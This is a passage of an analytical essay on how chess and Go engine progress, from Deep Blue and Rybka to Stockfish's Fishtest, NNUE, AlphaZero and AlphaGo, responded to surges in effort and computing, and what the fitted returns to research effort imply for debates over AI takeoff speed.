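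Fishtest saves time by stopping a test once the evidence is strong enough. As the results come in, it calculates how likely they would be if the change were worth, say, 2 points, and how likely they would be if it were worth nothing. The change passes if the results are 19 times as likely on the first assumption, and it fails if they are 19 times as likely on the second. These limits keep the risk of a wrong decision to about 5% in either direction. A change that passes in fast games must pass again in slower ones, and the maintainers review the code before accepting it.

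By mid-2018 volunteers had given Fishtest more than 1,200 years of processor time, equivalent to about 225 cores running day and night since 2013. A programmer testing at home might have had four to eight cores, so this was roughly a 30- to 60-fold increase. At 2 to 5 cents per core-hour, the computing would have cost a modest $200,000 to $500,000 over the five years.

Stockfish gained roughly 120 Elo in its first twelve months on Fishtest, more than twice the usual annual progress, without help from faster hardware. It then improved more slowly. In Hippke's figures, the 2021 version is 379 points stronger than the 2013 one on equal hardware. About 55 points probably came from NNUE, a change of method described below. The remaining 324 or so average about 40 a year over the eight years.

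How far this put Stockfish ahead depends on which earlier rate of software progress we compare it with. Software contributed about 25 points a year over the whole climb. At that rate, Stockfish would have gained 200 points in eight years instead of 324, a difference equal to two and a half years of progress. But Grace found that software added about 37 points a year between 2006 and 2013, and compared with that rate, Stockfish was only about half a year ahead.

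The surge in resources therefore had a visible effect at first but a modest one over the whole period. Gains may also have been getting harder to find. If so, Stockfish would have improved more slowly than before without Fishtest, and the volunteers contributed more than it appears. The detailed history of Stockfish's efficiency allows a more formal estimate, which belongs in the discussion of how strongly progress responds to effort.

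### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It used a neural network to suggest moves and score positions. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training for chess took about nine hours, so the games alone used about 45,000 chip-hours. Thirteen people wrote the paper, though much of their method came from earlier work on Go.

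AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play a match. It beat Stockfish 8, which ran on 64 processor threads, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score of 64% is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo, although after only 100 games the true lead could easily be anywhere between about 70 and 135. Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and that a fixed minute for each move prevented it from managing its time. DeepMind held a longer match under better conditions and published the result in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring 57.5% of the points, which is equivalent to a lead of 52 Elo.

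AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead of ordinary progress when DeepMind announced the first result. Its lead over Stockfish 8 was worth one to two years of progress, but that version was already a year old, and Stockfish was gaining about 40 points a year on equal hardware.

That gain is small for such a large surge in computing, but two things limit what we can conclude from it. DeepMind wanted to show that a general method could master several games, and it stopped training after a few hours. Strong engines also draw most of their games against each other, so even a large improvement in play adds few Elo points. An equally large surge in 1980 might have produced a much bigger jump.

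### Jumps without a surge

Vasik Rajlich released the first public version of Rybka at the end of 2005. He wrote it largely alone, though the chess master Larry Kaufman later helped with how Rybka 3 scored positions. Grace found large jumps in 2006 and 2008 on CCRL, a rating list kept by volunteers. Both came with new versions of Rybka, whereas twelve other times a different program took the lead are hard to see on the chart.

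The jump in 2008 looks larger on the Swedish list because the testers changed their computers at the same time. They doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit system, and the average program gained 120 points. AI Impacts put the whole jump at four years of progress, or about 200 points more than the trend. Subtracting the 120 points leaves about 80 points, or a little over a year and a half of progress.

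CCRL did not change its hardware in 2008, and on equal hardware Rybka 4.1 was 204 points above Rybka 1.1 from 2006. Almost all of that gain came in the 2008 jump. That is four years' worth of gains in about two years, so Rybka seems to have got about two years ahead of the trend on both lists. One programmer with a little help so gained at least as much on the trend as AlphaZero did.

The other jump came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2018 the programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record where each piece stands in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting over. Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted NNUE for Stockfish, which incorporated it in August 2020.

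Stockfish's developers measured a gain of about 90 points from NNUE in games against the previous version. Such games exaggerate differences, and scaling the gain down in line with Hippke's comparison gives about 55 points. NNUE therefore put Stockfish one to two years ahead, with only a handful of people and no data centre full of special chips.

However, NNUE partly depended on earlier surges. Its developers trained the first chess networks on positions that Stockfish had scored, so they benefited from all the earlier work on Stockfish, including years of volunteers' computing. DeepMind's success had also shown programmers that neural networks were worth trying. NNUE itself took little extra effort, but it might have come much later without AlphaGo and Fishtest.

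### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less even than in chess. In the Ing Challenge, an annual contest against strong young players, the record went from a handicap of seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change in three other years.

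Few people wrote Go programs. Grace lists nine by individuals or pairs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone, and five by university groups, such as Fuego and MoGo. If each university group had three to five members, 24 to 43 people worked on these programs. If they spent 20% to 40% of their working time on Go, as the chess programmers did on chess, that equals 5 to 17 people working full-time.

DeepMind's 2016 paper on its program AlphaGo had twenty authors. If each spent half their time on the project, together they did about as much work as the whole community that Grace describes. The project also had far more computing power. The version that played the European champion, Fan Hui, ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and DeepMind trained the networks on 50 graphics processors over several weeks.

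AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had become much stronger after learning only from games against itself.

The victory over Lee was closer to what the trend predicted than to what most experts expected. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and forecast that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. But progress slowed after his forecast, so the same extrapolation in 2015 would probably have given a later date.

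### How far ahead of the trend did DeepMind get?

In September 2021 Paul Christiano argued about AlphaGo with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI takeoff to be sudden. Christiano thought AlphaGo was a much smaller jump than Yudkowsky believed. He reasoned as follows:

1. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached the level of a strong amateur, 4 or 5 dan, by 2012.
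2. By DeepMind's own figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger about four years later. One of those stones came from using more computing during play, so this version was roughly on trend.
3. AlphaGo Zero gained about eight more stones. That put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, but about three of them came from extra computing.
4. The remaining lead was perhaps six years, or about five if DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the gain.

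Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He asked what the chess record would look like if people measured it by how many pawns the stronger player could give up. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for one that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He also thought that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had been as good as their ratings.

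Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only to mean a fixed number of Elo points (230 in DeepMind's conversion), and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. So the trend, at least, was not a product of hindsight. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, DeepMind's lead grew. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. DeepMind had therefore made sixteen years of progress in five, which put it eleven years ahead. Christiano took off at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some more because games between versions of a program exaggerate differences in strength. This gave seven to nine years, but he later said his best guess was probably ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

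The estimate of DeepMind's lead depends quite heavily on how stones are converted to points. If programs gained one stone a year and a stone is worth 230 points, then 3,200 points are fourteen years of progress, and DeepMind was nine years ahead before any deductions. A lead of seven to ten years seems a reasonable estimate, and it is much larger than any of the chess projects achieved.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint doesn't depend on which of these figures is right. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't look gradual beforehand. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a related argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added only a little to existing AI technology.

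Christiano attributed the jump to the lack of earlier effort. He argued that hardly anyone had invested in making Go programs better, so a serious project had a lot of room for improvement. DeepMind had put much more engineering into even its first version than anyone had put into a Go program before. If he is right, Go followed the pattern that critics of the chess evidence say chess would have followed, in which a neglected field makes slow and fairly steady progress, then jumps when a rich company takes an interest.

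### Did the chess curve bend where Yudkowsky expected?

In the same conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess engines over time would look like. Yudkowsky guessed that progress would speed up a bit at Deep Blue, level off afterwards, and then jump with DeepMind's Alpha programs. He said he didn't have strong opinions about it.

Deep Blue was on or below the line through the earlier machines, so the guess is wrong about it. Whether progress then levelled off depends on what we plot. IBM retired Deep Blue in 1997, and commercial programs took about five years to match its result against a world champion, so a graph of the single best machine would be nearly flat for that time. But ratings on the Swedish list of home machines and PC programs kept rising smoothly.

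Yudkowsky was closer to right about neural networks. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a clear jump in Stockfish's software efficiency in 2020, when the engine adopted a neural-network evaluation. The jump did not come directly from AlphaZero, which never appeared on a public rating list. It came nearly three years after AlphaZero, and Stockfish used a much smaller network of a different design. Yudkowsky didn't mention 2008, the year of the largest jump on the Swedish list, when there was no famous match and no large company was involved.

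### When the method and the resources change together

The table compares the cases. The last column gives the lead over the earlier trend in years.

| Case | People | Money or computing | Gain in Elo | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, to 1988 | up to 5 students | about $5,000; 4 to 5 times Belle's speed | 350 since 1983 | 2 |
| Deep Blue, to 1997 | 3 to 6 | about $5 million; 1,250 times Belle's speed | 500–650 since 1983 | −4 to −1 |
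| Stockfish with Fishtest, 2013–21 | from 3 to over 100, mostly part-time | 30 to 60 times the computing for tests | about 324, without NNUE | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 13 authors | over 5,000 TPUs for training | 52–100 over Stockfish 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Rybka, 2005–08 | 1, later 2 | ordinary PCs | about 200 | about 2 |
| NNUE, 2018–20 | a handful | mostly existing computers | 55–90 | 1 to 2 |
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, to 2017 | 20 authors in 2016 | over 1,000 processors | about 3,200 since 2012 | 7 to 10 |

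These cases show that a large increase in resources does not always produce a jump. Deep Blue had about a thousand times as much money as Deep Thought and was hundreds of times faster, yet it fell behind the trend, while the students who built Deep Thought had got ahead of it.

Rybka and NNUE don't show that resources are unimportant, since we know about them only because they succeeded. In 2005 there were perhaps 100 to 300 chess engines in development, most of them by one person, and hardly any made a visible jump. Of the four projects in the table that had a large surge in resources, one jumped by most of a decade's progress. A surge could therefore make a jump far more likely, even though most surges don't produce one and a few lone programmers do. But the four projects are famous, and well-funded projects that failed are easily forgotten, so the true success rate is probably lower than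 one in four.

We can't tell from AlphaGo how much the extra resources mattered, because DeepMind changed the method at the same time. Its networks made it quite unlike older Go programs, and training them took computing that a hobbyist could not have afforded. Even Yudkowsky, writing about AlphaGo Zero in 2017, left open whether rivals would be unable to copy it for lack of Google's chips or of DeepMind's expertise. To separate the two, we would need to see the old methods with DeepMind's budget, or the new methods with a university group's budget. Volunteers later built strong programs, such as Leela Chess Zero, from DeepMind's published designs, but copying a method that works takes far fewer resources than finding one.

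Deep Blue is the best example of a project that got far more resources but used roughly the old method, and its performance stayed close to the trend. This fits the view that money brings jumps mostly by helping people find or use new methods, but it is only one case, and in a different game.

The cases are also better evidence about the effect of adding computing than of adding people. IBM, the Fishtest volunteers and DeepMind all supplied far more computing, but the IBM team stayed at three to six people, and DeepMind's researchers spent only part of their time on chess. Stockfish gained many contributors, but most of them worked on it in their spare time. Nobody ever gave a chess project ten times as many full-time programmers as its rivals, which would have been the most direct test of the objection from effort.

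## How strongly does progress respond to effort?

The best evidence on how strongly chess progress responds to effort comes from the chess engine Stockfish. The amount of testing behind it has varied from day to day since 2013, and its developers recorded both the tests and the resulting gains. These records suggest that doubling the effort makes Stockfish's software improve about 30% faster. If the whole field had always responded in the same way, a hundred times as much effort would have cut the forty-year climb from beginner to champion to between 20 and 30 years. The objection from effort holds only if progress responds more strongly than that, though a figure from one modern engine may be a poor guide to the 1960s and 1970s.

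### The Jones law of motion

The estimate uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. For chess software it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is effort, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when current effort increases. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate. λ is often lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

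The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β were 0, the same effort would bring the same percentage gain every year. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more work, because programmers find the easy improvements first.

The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to effort, describes the long run. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_I and efficiency at a steady rate g_A. Then I^λ grows by λ × g_I a year, and A^(−β) shrinks by β × g_A. The two must cancel if efficiency is to keep growing at the same rate, so

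g_A = (λ/β) × g_I = r × g_I.

If r is 0.5, for example, effort has to grow by 10% a year to keep efficiency growing by 5% a year.

### What the Stockfish records show

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI fitted this law to Stockfish's history in *Estimating Idea Production*. For A, they used 255 measurements of the engine's rating, counting every 143 Elo points as an e-fold (roughly 2.7-fold) gain in efficiency. For I, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers test proposed changes.

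Progress is uneven, so they allowed for chance. In their version of the law, a given amount of effort usually brings a small gain or loss and occasionally a very large gain, such as the jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They looked for the values in the law that made the actual history most likely, then repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data to see how much those values changed.

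| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 31% |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 28% if effort stays the same |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | effort growing 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of about 8% |

On these figures, Stockfish's developers need 2.3 times as much effort after each doubling of efficiency (about 99 Elo) to keep improving at the same rate.

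If the number of tests had no effect on progress, a link this strong would appear by chance about four times in a thousand. The researchers also fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version that included effort as under one that ignored it. This is moderate evidence that effort matters, and the researchers say it is weaker than they would like.

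The evidence from Stockfish is still better than the evidence for the American economy, where the same method could not rule out that research effort had no effect. In the American data, the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years contained about as much information as three independent observations. Fishtest activity and Stockfish's efficiency moved together much less closely, so λ is easier to separate from β.

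### Why not just divide the growth rates?

Tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The division works only if effort and efficiency have both settled into steady growth. If a team receives a large number of computers and then never gets any more, its effort stops growing, but its engine keeps improving for years. Dividing by zero growth in effort would make r infinite. The improvement comes from the new level of effort, and it slows as the team uses up the easier ideas.

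Stockfish was in a similar position in 2013, when Fishtest had just multiplied its testing capacity. With an r of 0.825, growth of 23% a year in tests would sustain only 19% growth in efficiency. On this reading, most of the 55% came from improvements that could not have been found with less testing, and the pace could not have lasted without another surge in testing.

The value of r matters a great deal. A hundredfold increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 100^r, which is about 45 if r is 0.825 but about 63,000 if r is 2.4. These factors correspond to gains of roughly 540 and 1,580 Elo points.

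### Effort may follow promise

People choose when to work on Stockfish, and they may do more when they expect progress. The switch to a neural network in 2020 may have given developers many new things to try. If they ran more tests because improvements had become easier to find, tests and gains would rise together even if the extra tests achieved little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. The estimate would be too low if they ran more tests when progress stalled. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that this problem could overturn its finding that effort affects progress at all.

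The usual solution is to find something that changes the amount of effort but has no other connection with progress. A power cut that took a big donor's computers offline for a month would be ideal. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not find a suitable factor with enough data.

The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of programmers' effort, because a programmer might spend weeks on an idea and test it once, or try twenty values of one number in an afternoon. Every test needs an idea from a programmer and computer time from volunteers, so λ measures the response to both together. If programmers and computer time each accounted for half of the effect, ten times as many programmers with the same computers would raise the growth rate only 1.6-fold. The number of tests also leaves out work done elsewhere, such as the shogi programmers' development of the neural network that Stockfish adopted.

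The researchers use chess to illustrate how hard it is to choose a measure of effort. They could have counted only the people working on leading engines, or everyone working on game-playing programs. They note that the narrower group often grows much faster when a field is new, because it starts smaller. In the chess head counts, however, the wider community grew faster, so an estimate for the early decades would depend heavily on which group was counted.

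The conversion from Elo to efficiency adds another error. If it always exaggerates as much as it did for the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the developers' own matches, the correct r is about 0.65. This error alone is larger than the published standard error.

### Other estimates and their critics

These numbers attracted attention because they bear on AI takeoff. Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency A would then double the research effort I, so I would grow in proportion to A, and the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress would accelerate if r is above 1, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner, and would slow down if r is below 1.

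The same researchers also estimated r for four other kinds of software. Stockfish's range in the table is calculated from its standard error.

| Software | Measure of effort | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | tests per day | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
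| Solvers for logic problems | authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Each estimate below the first row uses a single average rate of progress, so its range is wide. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore gives Stockfish the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against runaway progress.

Later work has relied more on computer vision. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites the chess figure but considers it less relevant to today's AI, partly because the chess algorithms do not depend on deep learning. However, Stockfish has used a neural network since August 2020, and the data include the switch. Forethought suggests an r of about 1 to 4 for AI software, before adjusting for a fixed amount of computing. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and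 MacAskill (2025) give a range of 0.5 to 2 after that adjustment. They also cite the chess figure, and they estimate a chance of about 50% that better AI software alone would make progress accelerate.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from the 1.4 for computer vision, raises it to 4 to allow for new capabilities and better use of trained models, then lowers it to 1.2 (with a range of 0.4 to 3.6), mainly because computing would no longer grow. The result therefore depends at least as much on these judgments as on the original data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 1.25 for software in general and cites chess among the fields behind that figure. All four works rely on Epoch AI's study, so none of them independently supports its estimates.

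Ho, who helped produce the original estimates, has since criticised this way of using them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written with Parker Whitfill. They point out that counts of papers or staff miss ideas from neighbouring fields. They also object that Jones designed his law for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, not for a surge of several orders of magnitude. The law sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Under the law, with Stockfish's λ, a millionfold increase in effort would immediately make progress 225 times as fast, even if some experiments had to wait for the results of others.

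Extra researchers also achieve less if they have to share the same computers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at AI companies. Allowing for this cuts their estimates of r for AI by two-thirds, which puts them all below 1.

A later newsletter post from Epoch AI argues that even some of the progress credited to research effort came from bigger computers. Some new methods save little computing in small AI systems but a great deal in large ones, so companies that build larger systems appear to be making software progress even if nobody has found a new method. On the other hand, software for language models seems to have improved faster than earlier studies assumed, which would raise r. In chess, it is also hard to separate the effects of research and hardware, since some advances in chess software helped only on faster computers.

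### How much would ten times the effort have helped?

The calculations from here on apply Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's figures to the earlier history of chess, which their paper does not do.

Ten times the effort multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 10^0.392, or about 2.5. If software had contributed 25 of the 50 Elo points gained per year, it would contribute 62 with the extra effort, and total progress would rise from 50 to 87 points a year.

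Even that would not last, because programmers would reach the harder improvements sooner. If effort stayed at ten times its actual level, efficiency would eventually be 6.7 times (10^0.825) what it would otherwise have been. This would add about 270 Elo, about 180 of it in the first ten years.

| Effort, relative to actual | Immediate speed-up of software progress | Eventual lead in Elo | Years to gain 2,000 Elo |
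|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 40 |
| 10 times | 2.5-fold | 270 | 35 |
| 100 times | 6-fold | 540 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 15-fold | 810 | 25 |

The last column, which assumes that hardware kept adding 25 points a year, counts against the idea that a larger workforce would have completed the rise in playing strength in ten or fifteen years. Even if r were two standard errors higher, at 1.125, a hundredfold increase in effort would eventually put the field only about 740 points ahead, or just under fifteen years of ordinary progress.

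The start of Fishtest gave Stockfish 30 to 60 times as much computing for tests, which allows a rough check of the law. If software had been improving by 25 to 37 Elo a year before that, the law predicts a gain of 85 to 150 points in the first year, and Stockfish gained about 120. Over eight years the law predicts a gain of 460 to 670 points, with 260 to 380 of them due to the extra testing. In the developers' own matches, Stockfish without the neural network gained about 540 points, but only about 324 after correcting for the way such matches exaggerate differences. The law does reasonably well, but the check is far from independent because λ and β come from the same years of Stockfish's history. It is also rough because the volunteers' computers arrived gradually.

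### Constant effort and a flattening curve

If effort had stayed constant, the law predicts that software progress would have slowed down. In that case A^β rises in a straight line, so efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially and the Elo curve flattens. If software starts by adding 25 Elo a year, the results are:

| Years of constant effort | Software gain per year | Total software gain | Total at a steady 25 a year |
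|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 180 | 250 |
| 20 | 9 | 290 | 500 |
| 40 | 6 | 440 | 1,000 |

Effort has to grow to keep software progress at 25 Elo a year. If an e-fold gain in efficiency adds 143 Elo, then 25 Elo a year is 17.5% annual growth in efficiency. Dividing that by 0.825 gives the necessary growth in effort, about 21% a year (compounded continuously), or a doubling every 3.3 years. Dividing the growth rates is valid because the calculation assumes steady growth.

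The chess community did not grow nearly that fast. Between 1967 and 1986, effort should have increased 56-fold, but the estimated number of full-time equivalents rose only five- to sevenfold, and it hardly grew after that. With those head counts, the law implies that software's contribution fell from 25 Elo a year in 1967 to about 16 in 1986 and 8 in 2005. Yet Grace's comparison of engines on equal hardware suggests that software added about 37 points a year between 2006 and 2013.

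The tournament lists cannot have missed enough people to explain this. Even if only two full-time equivalents were working on chess in 1967, steady progress would have required more than 6,000 by 2005, twice the number of people one forum poster thought were interested in computer chess at all.

More computing power for testing is a much better explanation. A contributor to the forum discussion *The future of computer chess* points out that Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer cluster to build a program for laptops and phones. Earlier programmers had no such cluster, but their computers became faster every year, so the same person could try more ideas.

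Suppose people and computing counted equally as effort, and computing for development grew as fast as computing for play, which grew by 38% a year, or 32% compounded continuously. With the workforce growing by about 10% a year, effort would have grown by 21% a year from 1967 to 1986, exactly the rate required. After 1986, with a flat workforce, it would have grown by 16% a year, enough to sustain 19 Elo a year from software. The equal weights are a guess, so the close match is partly luck. But effort could clearly have grown rapidly even while the number of programmers stayed nearly constant.

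This explanation weakens the objection from effort in two ways. Effort was not constant if computing counts as effort, and adding programmers without adding computers would have achieved even less than the table of larger efforts suggests.

The conversion from Elo may also be wrong for weaker programs. It assumes 99 points per doubling of computing, but Hippke found a loss of about 225 points per halving at levels between 1900 and 2800. At 225 points per doubling, a gain of 25 Elo a year needs only 9% annual growth in effort, which is about how fast the head counts grew before 1986. A hundred times the effort would then have shortened the climb to about 22 years. However, matches between copies of Belle suggest 84 to 95 points per doubling, which would not solve the original problem, and no conversion explains steady progress after 1986 if effort was flat.

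Finally, returns to effort may have been higher in the early decades, when hardly anyone had explored the subject. If full-time equivalents are the right measure and software added 25 Elo a year throughout, r must have averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 from 1967 to 2005. That is close to the estimate for programs that solve logic problems, so it isn't absurd. It would also make the objection from effort viable, because with an r of 3.7, a hundredfold increase in effort would eventually have added about 2,400 Elo, more than the entire climb from beginner to champion. We can't check whether early returns were that high without knowing how much work went into individual programs each year, and the tournament lists are far too coarse for that.

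## What can chess tell us about fields where investment surges?

People cite the chess record as evidence that AI will take decades to pass through the range of human ability, and that it will do so without sudden jumps. The objection from effort seriously weakens the claim about time, because an investment surge could shorten those decades. It weakens the claim about jumps much less, because a surge that builds up over several years will probably speed up progress without causing jumps, and the surge in AI has so far built up this way.

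### Slow progress and gradual progress

Chess ratings rose both slowly and smoothly, so it is easy to confuse the two. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the start of the first nuclear reactor, where growth was smooth but fast. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled. After a final pull of twelve inches the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

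The team had time to react only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, growing just as smoothly but about 1,200 times as fast.

The usual terms of the takeoff debate add to the confusion. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff counts as "slow" because it includes this intermediate stage. Output would still grow about 19% a year during that stage, whereas the world economy now takes roughly fifteen years to double.

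When Grace argues that the human range is wide, she is talking about how long progress takes. In her 2013 report, she was also interested in jumps in progress, because their size suggests how abruptly advanced AI might arrive and how far a small group could get ahead of everyone else. If progress is gradual, people will at least meet weaker systems before stronger ones, and if it is also slow, they will have time to learn from the weaker ones.

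Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes it harder to tell fast progress from abrupt progress. Suppose a surge had made chess programs improve ten times as fast, by 500 rating points a year. By AI Impacts' measure, every year would have contained a ten-year jump. But ratings would have risen by only about 42 points a month, and programs would still have passed through every level from beginner to champion, in four years instead of forty. During a surge, the gap between one version and the next, or between the leader and its closest rival, is a better guide to whether progress is gradual.

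### The objection at full strength

Grace's and Yudkowsky's 2013 reports together contain most of the objection from effort, though neither author states it in full. For example, Grace expects mature AI to attract much more investment. She also expects superhuman researchers to be more productive than human ones, which is another reason not to rely on past rates of improvement.

Yudkowsky explains why a trend might break when investment changes. He suggests that we describe how chess programs improve with more computing and accumulated engineering hours, rather than how they improved over the years. On such a model, the chart of ratings against years partly reflects how much computing and work were added each year.

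This is an application of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the American central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, so forecasters need to model the underlying causes. In chess, the level of investment corresponds to the policy.

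Yudkowsky mentions the size of the chess effort only in passing. He writes that chess enthusiasts put in little work compared with the chip maker Intel, and yet a modern program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. He uses this to argue that better algorithms matter more than faster hardware. The earlier comparisons showed that the claim holds for strong recent engines but not for reaching the level of 1995. Critics of the chess evidence can still use it, since it suggests that a small amount of programming work achieved a great deal.

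The argument is that ratings rose by 50 points a year because the equivalent of a few dozen people worked on computer chess full-time while chips steadily improved. AI companies can multiply both the work and the computing. The forty years therefore reflect the chess community's resources as well as the width of the human range, and we can't use the chart to measure the width separately.

This is a good reason to distrust forty years as a forecast. How much more effort would have shortened the climb depends on the returns to effort. With Stockfish's returns, a hundredfold increase in effort would still have left a climb of 20 to 30 years. But the argument gives no reason to expect ratings to jump. With ten times as many programmers, programs rated 1500 would still have come before programs rated 2000, with a shorter wait between them.

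### Should a small field be jumpier?

Christiano thinks that jumps are most common in fields where few people work. In the 2021 conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says that big jumps are rare and become much rarer as a technology becomes more important. He distinguishes innovations from industries. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was useful, and by then building aeroplanes was turning into an industry. Few people worked on aeroplanes at first because the early ones could do so little.

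Larger fields can also be expected to progress more smoothly for a statistical reason. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent improvements of similar size, the ups and downs partly cancel. A field's progress in a given year will typically differ from its average by about 50% if it averages four such improvements a year, but by only about 5% if it averages 400.

Christiano's argument implies fairly directly that progress in a field as small as computer chess should have been jumpy, though he doesn't say so himself. Yet the largest jump on the Swedish list was worth only four years, and part of that came from a change of test computer. If a few dozen people, many working in the evenings, could make such steady progress, thousands of well-paid researchers should make even steadier progress. The small size of the effort therefore makes chess better evidence for gradual progress,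 contrary to what the critics say.

The argument is weaker than it looks because much of the smoothness came from outside the field. Faster computers contributed perhaps half of the gain in ratings, and the chip industry that supplied them was large and crowded. That half would have been smooth even if a single person had written all the chess programs. Only the software half can show whether progress in small fields is jumpy, and it was less smooth. Nearly all of the 256 points that software added between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump. Grace describes progress since the 1960s as smooth on the scale of years, except for the last five years of her data.

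Go was also a small field, and DeepMind got seven to ten years ahead of the trend in Go programs. Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, which fits his general rule. But it also means that small fields can differ in whether their progress jumps. Chess may have progressed gradually by chance, or perhaps no rich company arrived with a new method at the right moment.

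The statistical argument also assumes that no single improvement is much larger than the rest. If one idea is worth more than all the others combined, a larger workforce will find it sooner, but the improvement will be no smaller. A busy field can still make progress more gradual, because somebody is likely to try the idea while it is worse than existing methods, and others can watch it catch up. Christiano thinks deep learning has followed this course. Its early prototypes, above all the image-recognition program AlexNet, brought large and fast changes, but by 2021 a new idea was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

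### Where does a crowded field end?

Christiano's rule works only if we can say which field a discovery belongs to. The Go programmers that Grace listed did the work of about 5 to 17 full-time people. Deep learning, which DeepMind used to beat their programs, had far more researchers and the backing of large companies. AlphaGo was a jump in a neglected area, as the rule predicts, if the field is Go programming, but if the field is deep learning, the jump came from a crowded and well-funded field as soon as its researchers turned to a new task.

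The same problem arises with early flight. Hardly anyone was building aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many people had worked on balloons and airships. The rule doesn't predict anything if its defenders can respond to every surprise by defining the field as just the method that succeeded, then pointing out that few people had been working on it.

Defenders can reply that progress should look jumpier the more narrowly we define the field, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. They then have to define the field in advance, and it is reasonable to define it by the result people want, regardless of method. For AI, that might be the ability to do valuable work. A new method would then have to outdo everything the whole industry can already do, which is much harder than beating earlier versions of itself. This is a fair answer, but it leaves a lot to judgment,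 because until someone succeeds, it is not obvious whether "valuable work" is a single crowded field or many neglected ones.

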